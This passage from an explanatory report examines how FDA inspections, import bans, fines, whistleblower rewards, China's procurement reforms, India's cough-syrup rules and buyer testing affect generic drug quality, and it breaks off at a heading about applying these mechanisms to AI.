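| Generics from other countries | 1 | 21.1% |

The originals and the copies from strictly regulated countries passed every test, so being a copy did not in itself make a drug worse. The cheapest group did much worse, but it also came from countries with weaker regulators, so the effects of price and oversight are hard to separate. Within that group, higher-priced drugs were not better quality.

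The WHO had inspected some manufacturers in the cheapest group and published the results. Only 7.3% of these manufacturers' medicines were substandard, and they cost 33% less than the other generics in the group. Better companies may have been more willing to invite WHO inspections, so the inspections may not have caused the difference in quality. But these companies sold better copies than their competitors at a lower price, so they did not have to sell bad drugs to keep prices low.

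## Did inspections and penalties raise drug quality?

The FDA chooses which factories to inspect and can punish those that fail, so its record is better evidence than the WHO inspections of whether oversight changes how companies make drugs.

### From an inspection to a ban

The FDA inspects some factories before it approves a drug and others after a complaint or a tip. It also makes routine surveillance visits to factories whose drugs are already on sale. If the inspectors see possible violations, they list them on Form 483, and the company replies with its plans to fix them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA's One-Day Inspection Pilot* (2026) notes that a good reply can influence the grade the FDA gives the inspection. The best grade is "no action indicated". The next, "voluntary action indicated", leaves repairs to the company. The worst, "official action indicated", means the faults are serious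 enough for the government to act.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Warning letter | The FDA tells the company, in public, that it has seriously broken the rules |
| Import alert | Border officials can refuse drugs from a foreign factory until it fixes its faults |
| Seizure, injunction or consent decree | A court has drugs seized, orders a company to stop, or approves an agreement that binds it to make repairs |
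| Prosecution | The Department of Justice brings criminal charges, which can lead to fines and forfeiture |
| Debarment | The FDA bars a person or company from taking part in drug applications |

Few inspections lead to any of these steps. In the fiscal year ending in September 2024, the FDA carried out 972 routine and for-cause inspections and sent 105 warning letters to drug factories (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic*). The FDA can also act without visiting a factory, and more than 60% of that year's quality-related additions to the import alert list came from requests for a factory's records.

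Obstructing an FDA inspection is a crime. McGuireWoods' *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities* (2025) calls this law powerful but underused, and says it covers withholding records, redacting them without good reason and limiting inspectors' photographs.

### Paying for inspectors, and keeping them

Since 2012, generic drug makers have paid the FDA fees for their applications and factories. According to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), these fees fund 87 of the 210 investigators in the agency's human and animal drug inspectorate. Miller (2025), the FDA's head of inspections, told a conference of generic drug makers that when government funding lapsed in 2025, the agency gave priority to fee-funded surveillance inspections, among other work.

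By 2015 the FDA was inspecting more drug factories abroad than at home. The fees helped, but the agency had also opened offices in other countries, so we can't credit the whole increase to the fees.

Funding has not solved the shortage of inspectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Drug Safety* (2024) that vacancies among drug investigators rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost the same number. Seven of nine posts in China and four of seven in India were vacant.

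Investigators left mostly because of the travel and the pay. One trip to China involved 41 hours in transit before a Monday inspection. A replacement typically needs two or three years of experience before inspecting foreign factories alone, and experienced colleagues have to spend time training new investigators.

As a result, the FDA visits most factories less often than it would like. In fiscal 2024 it inspected 34% of the Indian sites on its list, 28% of the Chinese ones and 24% of the American ones. At those rates, it would inspect an average Indian factory about every three years and an American one about every four. According to RAPS, Sweeney said the agency has not managed surveillance visits every two years because it concentrates on riskier factories.

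### The same factories, with and without notice

American factories usually get no warning of an inspection, while foreign ones have had up to 12 weeks' notice. A company can use that time to repair equipment or to destroy records. According to McGuireWoods, the FDA announced nearly 90% of foreign inspections in advance.

In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot programme of unannounced inspections in India, and later extended it to China. "Unannounced" meant at most 72 hours' notice, and often less than an hour. *Preannounced Regulatory Inspections* (Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh, 2025) compared the grades that Indian factories received in the pilot with the grades the same factories had received in earlier, preannounced inspections. Ball told the Senate that the odds of the worst grade were nearly 250% higher in the unannounced inspections.

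A 250% increase in the odds of the worst grade means a smaller percentage increase in its probability. If 10% of announced inspections end in the worst grade, the odds are 1 to 9. A 250% increase multiplies those odds by 3.5, giving 3.5 to 9, or a probability of 28%. A starting rate of 5% would rise to about 16%, and the 13% that India recorded in fiscal 2024 would rise to about 34%.

Comparing each factory with itself removes many differences between good and bad companies. But the announced inspections came before the pilot, and the pandemic interrupted inspections in between, so some factories may have become worse. The FDA also sent two investigators on each unannounced visit, for safety, while most earlier foreign inspections had only one, and two people may notice more problems than one even when the factory is warned. The increase is large enough that surprise probably accounts for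 much of it, but 250% may overstate its effect.

The FDA's own evaluation could separate these causes better, because the pilot also includes announced inspections from the same period. By May 2024 the agency had started 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 announced inspections in China. It plans about 250 of each kind.

Even a perfect estimate from Wright and colleagues' comparison would show only how many faults inspectors find. Suppose 30 of 100 factories have serious faults, and inspectors catch 10 of the 30 when they give notice and 28 when they arrive unannounced. Catching more factories doesn't change the drugs they have already made. Quality improves only if the factories that inspectors catch make repairs, or if others fix their faults because they expect a surprise visit. The comparison doesn't measure either effect.

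Ball also told the Senate that Indian factories with announced inspections had significantly more reports of serious harm than similar American factories with unannounced ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of advance notice, because the factories were also in different countries and adverse event reports are hard to compare between countries.

Surprise visits also take more of inspectors' time. In the first phase of the Indian pilot, inspectors arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another whose staff said it wasn't ready. If each visit needs two investigators instead of one, the same staff can make only half as many visits. Surprise visits may still be worthwhile, because at the rates in the example, 50 unannounced inspections would find 14 seriously faulty factories, while 100 announced ones would find 10.

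In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories. Sweeney reported that by that October the pilot was about 61% complete and its evaluation was unfinished, and named staffing, logistics and cost as the main difficulties. The number of unannounced drug inspections in India and China rose again in fiscal 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

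The FDA is also trying one-day inspections at lower-risk sites, which would let it reach more of them. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that the agency had completed 46 by late April 2026 and that most found nothing requiring action. Commissioner Marty Makary, who had promoted both programmes, resigned soon afterwards.

### When the inspectors stayed home

In March 2020, the FDA stopped most inspections because of the pandemic, but factories kept making drugs. This created a natural experiment. If inspections keep drug quality up, quality should have fallen.

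*FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023) examines inspections from 2012 to 2022. In 2022, foreign inspections were still 79% below their 2019 level and domestic inspections were 35% below theirs. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in the worst grade, and both shares had doubled by 2021, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023).

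Much of the doubling may come from which factories the FDA visited rather than from a fall in quality. The factories it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of violations as those it didn't inspect. As an invented example, suppose factories with a bad history fail 30% of the time and others 5%. If a quarter of the inspected factories have a bad history, 11% of inspections end in failure. If half do, the failure rate rises to nearly 18% without any factory getting worse.

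The total number of bad grades did not rise either. GAO's figures imply about 220 in fiscal 2019, when the FDA made 1,671 drug inspections, and about 110 in fiscal 2021, when it made 365. With fewer inspections, the FDA probably missed many bad factories.

Cuddy and colleagues found better evidence that factories tended to comply worse with the rules the longer they had gone without an inspection. The FDA normally inspects risky factories sooner, so factories with long gaps should look better than average, and the opposite result suggests that inspections help. But during the pandemic the FDA also chose to inspect factories with bad histories after long gaps, which could produce the same pattern. The pause therefore gives moderate support to the idea that regular inspections keep companies careful, but no reliable estimate of how much.

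### Bans with exceptions

An import ban can end a foreign factory's American sales, but it can also leave patients without drugs that few other factories make. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that since 2013 the FDA had quietly exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from bans on more than 20 foreign factories, nearly all in India.

Sun Pharma's factory at Halol, in western India, had one of the longest histories of violations. In 2014 FDA inspectors found a leaking ceiling in a sterile area and no procedures to prevent contamination of injectable drugs. Sun promised repairs and pledged $218 million for improvements. The FDA sent a warning letter in 2015, and inspectors kept finding problems on later visits. The agency didn't ban imports from the factory until December 2022, and it exempted more than a dozen drugs. Five were still exempt when inspectors returned in June 2025 and found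 practically the same faults as 11 years earlier, according to ProPublica.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of this period, defended the exemptions as practical. A cancer patient who can't get a drug faces a serious and immediate danger, while a drug from a badly run factory may well be fine. Companies had to do extra tests on exempted drugs, with outside oversight, so these drugs may have received more checks than usual.

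This is a good argument for some exemptions, but not for the way the FDA handled them. Some of the companies had already given the agency unreliable test records, yet it still relied on them to arrange the extra tests and did not routinely test the drugs itself. Woodcock said testing was expensive but would have increased confidence in the drugs. The agency also largely kept the exemptions from the public, so hospitals that could have bought from other suppliers had no reason to.

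Nobody knows whether the exempted drugs hurt anyone. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, which cited about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. Such complaints don't prove that a drug caused the harm, and the FDA received some about other makers' versions too.

Exemptions weaken the threat of a ban most for companies whose drugs patients can't easily get elsewhere. Suppose a factory earns $100 million a year from American sales, of which $60 million comes from drugs that few others make. A full ban would cost it all $100 million a year, but a ban that exempts those drugs would cost it only $40 million. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss from a full ban is $10 million. Surprise inspections might raise that chance to 28%, but with the exemptions the expected loss would be only $11.2 million. The FDA could therefore find far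 more faults without giving this company much more reason to avoid them.

The FDA could also have refused to approve new drugs from companies with bad records, which would have reduced their future profits without taking existing drugs off the market. Instead, it has granted Sun more than 250 generic approvals since the late 2000s. Woodcock said the agency feared that companies would sue if it turned them down because of their past behaviour. Refusing approvals would also have meant less competition and higher prices for some drugs, but it would have kept the FDA from becoming so dependent on factories it didn't trust.

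Import bans sometimes lead to repairs. According to ProPublica, most of the factories on its list of exemptions are no longer under a ban, and the FDA lifts a ban only after a factory makes the necessary fixes, so Halol may be an unusually bad case. But a lifted ban means that the factory satisfied inspectors, who had often announced their visits, and we have no measurements of the drugs before and after the repairs.

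### Does strict enforcement cause shortages?

In 2016 GAO found that factories with the worst inspection grade tended to have drug shortages soon afterwards. If the grade causes the shortage, inspectors have a reason to be lenient. According to the FDA, the 2023 shortages of cisplatin and carboplatin, two cancer drugs, followed an inspection that found quality problems at one company's factory. Up to 500,000 Americans a year may have a cancer that doctors would treat with such drugs.

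But badly run factories are likely both to fail inspections and to have breakdowns, so a shortage after a bad grade may have happened anyway. In *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (2025), Wang, Anand and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the grade from the effect of bad management. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects the grade but has no other connection with shortages. For example, if some inspectors were stricter than others and the FDA assigned them by chance, researchers could compare factories that drew strict inspectors with those that drew lenient ones. Any difference in later shortages would then come from the grades, not from how well the factories were run.

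Wang and colleagues found the opposite of what GAO found. Factories with the worst grade were 96.4% less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and those with the middle grade 77.2% less likely, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from the business school where two of the researchers work. Wang's explanation is that inspections expose quality problems, and fixing them also makes production more reliable.

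The direction of this result is more believable than its size. If a factory normally had a 10% chance of a shortage, a 96.4% reduction would leave it with less than 0.4%, which seems too low for a factory that has just failed an inspection. The FDA also softens penalties when it expects a shortage, as it did for Sun, so we can't infer from the result what would happen if it enforced every ban in full. An average can also hide rare disasters, so a regulator can reasonably worry about cisplatin even if most bad grades don't harm supply.

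Still, this is the best evidence that strict findings change what happens inside a factory, because it concerns what the factory did afterwards rather than what inspectors saw. The evidence is indirect, since a factory can deliver large quantities of low-quality drugs on time. Ball co-wrote both this study and the one on unannounced inspections, so they don't come from independent groups.

Low prices make shortages harder to avoid. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, argues in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3* that older generics often sell for less than it costs to make, check and distribute them safely. A company facing such losses may skimp on quality or stop making the drug. Stricter inspections make skimping riskier but don't make safe production profitable, so some companies will leave the market.

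### Fines and rewards

Ranbaxy's $500 million settlement in 2013 did not end falsification at other drug companies. In 2022 FDA inspectors found that workers at a factory owned by Intas, another Indian company, had destroyed testing records and poured acid on some of them. In January 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Global Calcium, whose staff had deleted electronic records during an inspection, according to McGuireWoods.

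There might have been more fraud without the punishment, so these cases don't prove that it had no effect. By the Indian industry's figures, the share of inspections with the worst grade halved in the decade to 2024, as we would expect if companies had become more careful. But import bans, more frequent inspections and reforms in India could also explain the fall, and there is no comparison group of companies that never heard about Ranbaxy.

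The size and timing of the penalty suggest that fines alone are a weak deterrent. Ranbaxy paid $500 million eight years after Thakur first went to the FDA. At an interest rate of 10%, $500 million due in eight years is worth about $233 million today. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of paying, the expected cost would be about $23 million. Ranbaxy's sales of generic Lipitor were $600 million in the first six months. Not all of that was profit, and a company that gets caught may also lose its factories' access to the American market. But managers who expect neither prosecution nor a personal fine may care more about this year's sales than about a later penalty on the company.

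Rewards for whistleblowers can raise the chance that companies get caught. American law lets people who expose fraud against government programmes share the money the government recovers, as Thakur did. Employees can see what an announced inspection misses, and they helped expose the problems at both Ranbaxy and GlaxoSmithKline's Cidra factory.

It is less clear that the money made the whistleblowers speak, since the one at Cidra first reported the problems inside the company. Rewards may matter more to later employees, who know that reporting fraud can end a career but have seen that it can also pay. But nobody has measured whether reports from Indian factories increased after Thakur's award, and a reward can improve quality only if the regulator acts on the report.

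### Which tools have the best evidence?

The ranking below concerns evidence that a tool changed quality. A tool with little evidence may still work well.

| Rank | Tool | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspection findings that call for repairs | Fewer shortages in the following year | Moderate, but indirect |
| 2 | Regular inspections | Worse compliance after longer gaps | Moderate to weak |
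| 3 | Import bans | Most factories on ProPublica's list made repairs, but Halol did not | Weak and mixed |
| 4 | Unannounced inspections | Far more serious faults found in the same factories | Strong for detection, weak for quality |
| 5 | Whistleblower rewards | A few major frauds exposed | Weak |
| 6 | Fines and prosecution | Falsification continued at other companies | Weak |
| 7 | Warning letters | Halol had similar faults ten years after its letter | Very weak, from one case |
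| – | Consent decrees and debarment | No comparison of companies with and without them | Unknown |

Unannounced inspections rank fourth here because researchers have not yet shown that factories under the pilot went on to make better drugs. They would probably rank first as a reform to try next, because they have the clearest effect on the chance of discovering violations, and a company that could be inspected any day has to keep its records and equipment in order all year.

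Most of this evidence is indirect because the FDA has seldom tested the drugs themselves. David Ridley, one of Cuddy's co-authors, argues in *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* (Duke University's Fuqua School of Business) that more testing is among the best ways to hold manufacturers accountable. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more often, using drugs it buys from pharmacies and wholesalers, and publish the results. Roy (2026) reports in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* that the agency did not say how many drugs it would test or what would happen to companies whose drugs failed. If the FDA tests drugs from the same factories before and after surprise inspections, it could find out whether those inspections improve the drugs in addition to uncovering more faults.

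## Did home-country reforms, buyers and quality ratings raise drug quality?

The FDA can shut a foreign factory out of the American market, but only the factory's own government can close it. Large buyers can also refuse the factory's drugs. In the reputation theory, a company's honesty depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much profit it would then lose. A reform can therefore make cheating more likely to be caught, make honesty more profitable, or help buyers tell which drugs are good. China tried the first two within a few years of each other.

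### China's amnesty for bad data

In July 2015 China's drug regulator ordered companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 pending applications. The companies had until 25 August to confirm the data or withdraw without penalty, according to BioCentury's *China FDA says sponsors must verify data in drug applications* (2015). After that, the regulator could inspect without notice and ban a company from filing any application for three years if it had submitted false data, as Fierce Pharma's *China FDA wants signed internal audits on clinical trial applications this month* reports.

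Few companies used the amnesty at first. They had withdrawn 317 applications by 28 August, about a fifth of the total, according to the *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) by CFDI, the regulator's inspection centre. Inspections began in October, the first rejections came on 11 November, and companies then withdrew hundreds more applications. By the end of June 2016 they had withdrawn 1,193 of the 1,429 applications that depended on trial data, or 83%, according to The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016). Nearly three quarters of those withdrawals came after the August deadline, so the inspections and rejections probably persuaded more companies to withdraw than the amnesty did. When the centre began to announce which applications it would inspect next, and gave companies ten working days to withdraw them, companies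 withdrew 16 of the first 69.

Companies could withdraw for reasons other than fraud, such as lost records or doubt that their paperwork would satisfy an inspector, and they could apply again later, so the 83% isn't a fraud rate. Shine's *30 new drugs rejected on falsified data* reports that by the end of September 2016 the regulator had verified 117 applications and rejected 30 of them, about 26%, because of doubts about authenticity. That isn't the original fraud rate either, because many companies with bad data had presumably withdrawn before they were inspected.

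Bioequivalence studies accounted for 26 of the 30 rejections, although inspectors looked at about as many larger clinical trials as bioequivalence studies. In some studies, the laboratory used the company's copy instead of the original drug, so it compared the copy with itself. One set of test results was dated mid-2010, but the instrument's factory certificate was dated March 2011. An employee who joined a hospital in August 2008 had signed its temperature records from January of that year.

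The campaign kept doubtful drugs off the market, but it applied only to pending applications, so companies could keep selling the generics that China had already approved.

### Retesting older generics

China had approved many of those generics under loose rules. *A Case Study of Pharmaceutical Pricing in China* reports that inspectors in Shanghai had found 3% of domestic drugs substandard, compared with less than 0.1% of imported ones. In March 2016 the government ordered makers of older generics to show that their products matched the originals, mainly through bioequivalence tests. It started with tablets and capsules approved before October 2007 that were on the national essential medicines list. Their makers had until the end of 2018 to comply, according to *The Impact of the Consistency Evaluation Policy of Generic Drugs*.

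The 2016 order seems to have achieved little by itself. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic effects of China’s national volume-based procurement on generic drug consistency evaluation*, counted the generics that passed each month from 2013 to 2024 and found no significant change after the order. The number began to rise after November 2018, when the government made passing a condition for generics in a new bulk purchasing programme.

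Bulk purchasing probably explains only part of the increase. Companies need time to develop and test a product, so some of the passes after 2018 may have been late responses to the 2016 order, whose first deadline fell at almost the same time. New generics submitted from July 2020 also count as certified once approved, which raises the later totals. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the extra growth is 2.9 certifications per month in the abstract but 1.6 in the table for that analysis. But certifications of the drugs on each purchasing list peaked before or when the list came out, as we would expect if companies were hurrying to qualify for the tender.

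### How bulk purchasing works

China's health insurance agency adds up public hospitals' orders for a drug and invites companies to bid to supply them. Winners get a guaranteed volume, usually 60% to 80% of what the hospitals asked for, and don't have to promote the drug hospital by hospital. Yang (2025) notes in *Drug Centralized Procurement in China* that this has also reduced the bribery once common in Chinese drug sales.

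The first pilot cut some prices by up to 96%, according to *China Takes Significant Steps to Consolidate Generic Drug Industry and Lower Prices* (Tao, Johnson and Zhou, 2018). Yang gives an average cut of about 50% for the first nine rounds and over 70% for the tenth, in December 2024.

The programme also pushed untested generics out of hospitals. According to the agency, originals and generics that had passed the new evaluation rose from about half of the market before bulk purchasing to about 95% afterwards. This is the clearest gain from China's reforms, because far fewer patients now take a copy that nobody has properly compared with the original. But passing the evaluation doesn't guarantee the quality of what a company makes after it has won a tender at half the old price.

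A big, low-priced contract can make skimping on quality more tempting. In the invented example below, making a tablet properly costs 4 cents, and a company can save 1 cent per tablet by using worse ingredients or fewer checks. If it is caught, it loses three years of the profit it would have earned by making the tablets properly.

| | Before the tender | After the tender |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tablet | 10 cents | 5 cents |
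| Tablets per year | 20 million | 100 million |
| Honest profit per year | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| Saving from skimping per year | $0.2 million | $1 million |
| Yearly chance of discovery needed to keep the company honest | 6% | 33% |

The company still earns almost as much by being honest, but it needs much closer supervision. The guaranteed volume also makes it harder for customers to punish poor quality, because a hospital that dislikes a winning drug still has to meet its quota. A doctor in Shanghai told Caixin that these quotas left no room to prescribe the originals (*Record 10 Brand Name Drugs Win China Bulk Buying Bids*, 2026). The regulator therefore has to deter much of the poor quality that the threat of lost sales would deter in an ordinary market.

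### Identical numbers

Public anger over the programme broke out soon after the tenth round, in which one company won by pricing an aspirin tablet below one cent. According to the BBC's *'Ineffective' generic drugs fuel rare public anger in China*, Zheng Minhua, who heads a department at a Shanghai hospital, complained in January 2025 that patients' blood pressure wouldn't go down and that anaesthetised patients wouldn't sleep. Twenty doctors, including Zheng, told the city's authorities that low prices were tempting unethical companies to cut corners.

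Days later Xia Zhimin, a doctor in Hangzhou, pointed out that some generics' published bioequivalence results matched the original drugs' results to two decimal places. Exact matches had also raised suspicion at Ranbaxy. The regulator took the data offline, then blamed "editorial errors" made when it published the results in 2019 and 2021. It said it had corrected the figures for two drugs, according to RealTime Mandarin's *Doctors question reliability of China-made drugs*. Xia's article disappeared from the internet.

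The explanation may be true. Caixin's *Discrepancies Persist in Generic Drug Approval Data Despite Regulator's Efforts* (2025) reports that the records of four drugs still contained errors after the regulator restored the data in February. One manufacturer confirmed that the published figures differed from those it had submitted, which supports the explanation of a publishing mistake. An antibiotic and a hepatitis drug also had identical results. The same contract research company had managed both trials, and those involved blamed an outdated template.

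Sloppy copying is less serious than fraud, but it is still a failure of data integrity. Staff at one company told Caixin that they paid little attention to the published figures as long as the drug was approved. The original laboratory records would show whether the figures were miscopied or faked, but the regulator published corrected summaries instead of those records.

### Did low prices undo the gain?

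The insurance agency, which runs the programme, sent investigators to Shanghai and concluded that the complaints were mostly based on isolated cases and personal impressions. *Study says generic drugs are as effective as branded ones* (Wang, 2025) reports that a hospital study found a generic blood pressure drug as safe and effective as the original. The bowel-cleansing solution chosen in the tenth round had not reached public hospitals, so it could not have caused the complaints about laxatives. That answers one complaint well, but the agency was judging its own policy.

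Zhang and Zhang (2026) later reviewed the clinical evidence more thoroughly in *Clinical efficacy and safety of medicines procured through China’s national volume-based procurement*, which collected 81 studies of drugs that had won tenders. In the main comparison with the original drugs, 60 of 62 results on effectiveness and 55 of 65 on safety showed no significant difference. Four safety results favoured the original and three favoured the cheaper drug. Among patients taking tablets of the antibiotic moxifloxacin, 6.8% of those on the winning generic had adverse reactions, compared with 2.4% of those on the original.

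The review makes a large, general loss of effectiveness unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate loss in some products. Among the studies for which Zhang and Zhang could do the calculation, the typical one would have missed any fall in the response rate smaller than 16.5 percentage points. If the original worked for 90% of patients, a generic that worked for 75% could easily have passed as equally good. In 21 studies, patients started enrolling more than a year before the drug entered the programme or the study barely overlapped with the programme, so some patients in the "cheap" group took the drug before its price fell. Zhang and Zhang also rechecked 24 of the studies and found six with statistics that didn't match their own data.

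Regulators have found that some tender-winning products were badly made. Caixin's *China's Bulk Drug Procurement Program Hits Quality Snags as Regulators Oust Suppliers* (2026) reports that they disqualified more than ten drug and device companies in 2025 over serious defects. A maker of an injectable heart drug later lost its contract and may not bid again until the end of 2027. But only nine of the more than 1,600 winning products from the first nine rounds lost their status over quality risks. Zhang and Zhang add that three of those nine were originals, which doesn't fit the idea that only the cheapest makers cut corners. Failures were also rare in national sampling. According to Cisema, a consultancy, 99.4% of the 20,604 batches tested in 2024 met the standard, though the sampling covered all kinds of medicines, not just tender winners.

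More worryingly, companies may change how they make a drug after it passes the evaluation. Caixin reports that some have switched to cheaper processes, and that others passed with a process that doesn't work at factory scale. Provincial regulators handle all but the major changes, and they may be lenient with a local employer. A routine laboratory test might miss either kind of change, because a tablet can contain the right amount of the drug and still release it at the wrong speed.

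The evidence doesn't establish that low tender prices lowered quality, because nobody has published tests of the same products before and after their prices fell. But the Chinese government has treated the risk as real. In July 2025 it announced that it would no longer simply use the lowest bid as the reference for other prices (China Policy, *NHSA 'anti-involution' in drug procurement*). Since the eleventh round of tenders, that October, winning drugs have had to come from production lines with no violations in the previous two years. Caixin's *China Eases Drug Procurement Rules, Keeps Winning Bids Secret* (2025) reports that the government also kept the winning prices secret for the first time. The twelfth round, in 2026, added annual quality reviews and a pledge not to downgrade packaging. Ten original drugs won in that round, compared with none in the tenth. Inspectors have now visited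 more than 800 companies from the first eleven rounds, concentrating on drugs that are hard to make or whose prices fell furthest. That is the right focus in the example above, where the makers of such drugs need the most supervision.

### India's cough syrups

India's main reform followed deaths abroad. In October 2022 the World Health Organization warned about four syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals after about 70 children died in The Gambia. The syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial solvents that destroy the kidneys. These solvents can get into a medicine when a company buys cheap or mislabelled ingredients and doesn't test them. India's government said its own tests of the syrups found no contamination. That December, Uzbekistan linked the deaths of children there to syrups from another Indian company, Marion Biotech.

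India then took three steps. Central and state inspectors began joint visits to factories they considered risky. From June 2023, exporters had to get cough syrups tested at an approved laboratory before shipping them. At the end of 2023, the government revised Schedule M, the part of India's drug rules that sets out good manufacturing practice. The revision moved the rules closer to international standards, for example by requiring companies to review each product's quality every year and manage risks systematically. Companies with a turnover above 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million) had six months to comply. Smaller ones had a year, which the government later extended to the end of 2025 for those that submitted an upgrade plan.

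In the autumn of 2025, before that last deadline, more than 20 children died in the state of Madhya Pradesh after taking Coldrif, a syrup that Sresan Pharmaceutical made in Tamil Nadu. A state laboratory found 48.6% diethylene glycol in a sample, almost 500 times the permitted limit of 0.1%. Inspectors then found hundreds of violations at the factory. Tamil Nadu cancelled the company's licence, and police arrested its owner.

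The deaths are better evidence about enforcement, which failed badly, than about the revised Schedule M, which many small companies didn't yet have to follow. The old rules already required Indian companies to test their ingredients, and a laboratory identified the poison soon after officials asked it to look. Sresan sold Coldrif within India, so the compulsory test for exported syrups didn't apply. The joint inspections had reached about 900 of India's roughly 10,000 factories by 2025, and a small company could reasonably expect not to see an inspector for years. Stricter rules do little to raise the chance of discovery unless inspections also increase.

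Factories that sell to strict markets probably make better drugs than those that don't, since foreign inspectors visit them too. A former researcher told Caixin that smaller Chinese drug makers lack the discipline of the country's large exporters. This is only an opinion, and exporters also tend to be bigger and richer, and that, rather than foreign inspections, might explain any difference. Exporting alone isn't enough, since some buyers can't check what they import. Maiden, for example, sold its syrups to a country with little capacity to test them.

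### Buyers who check for themselves

A poor country can rely on a stricter regulator's judgement through the World Health Organization's prequalification programme, which began in 2001. A company that wants to join submits data on a medicine for a disease such as HIV, tuberculosis or malaria. The organization reviews the data and can inspect the factory and the laboratory that ran the bioequivalence study. Large donors such as the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of those three diseases, generally buy only medicines that have passed this review or that a strict regulator has approved.

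Prequalification inspectors can discover fraud, as they did at Semler and at the laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. A company that passes can also bid for large orders that its careless rivals can't, so it has more to lose if it's caught cheating. The best evidence that prequalification works is that Gabel and colleagues found a lower rate of substandard medicines among companies the organization had inspected, though better companies may be more willing to apply.

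Some American buyers test the drugs themselves or pay a laboratory to do it. The military is working with Valisure to rate suppliers green, yellow or red. A 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Schulman and Kellermann, included in Clark-Joseph's Senate testimony, gives some of the results. Of 21 suppliers of the antibiotic vancomycin, 20 were green. Of 12 suppliers of the transplant drug tacrolimus, only four were green. Four were yellow and four were red because some pills dissolved too fast. Since Valisure found no link between price and quality, a buyer with test results could often avoid bad suppliers without paying more.

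Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, already requires independent tests for certain generics. This shows that a large buyer can afford testing. Clark-Joseph says it proves that the approach works at scale, but there are no published comparisons of Kaiser's drugs, or its suppliers' factories, before and after the requirement. Kaiser and the military each buy only several percent of America's drugs. If a buyer with 5% of the market rejects a supplier, that supplier can sell the same pills to the other 95%. The buyer's patients get better drugs, other patients may get slightly worse ones, and the supplier has little reason to improve unless more buyers require tests.

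Governments can test drugs on everyone's behalf. Schulman and Kellermann describe a network of official laboratories in Europe that can sample a drug at any stage, from manufacture to sale. They argue that the United States should also publish quality scores so that hospitals, pharmacies and patients can act on them.

### Stars on the label

In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that drug labels show a drug's origin and quality. In a working paper that co-author Ball described to the Senate, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how people would respond by showing thousands of consumers and pharmacists pairs of equivalent generics from the United States, Canada, China and India.

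When the label gave only the country, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones. When it also gave a quality rating out of five stars, the rating mattered more than the country. People preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American or Canadian one, but when all the drugs had five stars, people still preferred the American and Canadian ones.

A label that gives only the country would therefore be a poor reform. A well-run Indian factory would have little reason to stay better than its neighbours, because of the free-riding problem that Akerlof described. A rating for each product would let the factory earn back what it spends on quality.

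But Villa and colleagues measured what people said they would choose, without requiring them to pay more, wait for an order or change pharmacies. In practice most patients take the version their pharmacy stocks, which a purchasing manager has usually chosen on price. Ratings would change the market only if those managers used them too, perhaps because patients complained about two-star drugs.

The experiment also assumed that the stars were accurate. Ball suggests building them from the FDA's existing risk scores for each factory. Those scores rely partly on past inspections, and the FDA announced most of its visits to Indian factories in advance, so some bad factories might start with four stars. A misleading rating could do more harm than no rating, because buyers would stop looking for other signs of trouble.

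The FDA has been developing its own rating, called quality management maturity. Assessors look beyond whether a factory obeys the rules, to things such as how committed its managers are to quality and how well it prevents problems. The agency tried its method on nine volunteer factories in 2024 and ran a second trial in 2025. It did not publish the factories' scores, so buyers could not use them to choose a supplier. The programme is also voluntary, and the factories that volunteer are likely to be those with the least to hide.

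### What each measure changes

| Measure | Chance of discovery | Profit from honesty | What buyers can see | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2015 data checks | Higher | No direct change | Little change | Companies withdrew 83% of applications; effect on drugs unknown |
| China's retesting with bulk purchasing | Higher before approval | More sales, smaller margins | Whether a drug passed | Tested products rose from about 50% to 95% of the market |
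| India's revised Schedule M | Higher only with more inspections | No direct change | Nothing new | Too early to judge |
| Prequalification | Higher | Higher | Whether a drug passed | Fewer substandard drugs, but companies choose to apply |
| Testing by buyers | Higher | Higher if the buyer is large | A great deal, for that buyer | Large differences between suppliers; no proof that they improved |
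| Public star ratings | No direct change | Higher if buyers respond | A great deal, if the stars are accurate | Stated choices only |

China's experience suggests that a quality test works better when sales depend on it, and that a buyer who then chooses on price alone gives the winner a reason to skimp on quality. Clark-Joseph told the Senate committee in June 2026 that Representatives Rich McCormick and Rosa DeLauro would introduce a bill to make the US military consider chemical test results when it buys drugs. A supplier could then win a contract because its pills were cleaner, which neither China's tenders nor most American purchasing now allows.

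## Which of these mechanisms could raise safety standards among AI followers?

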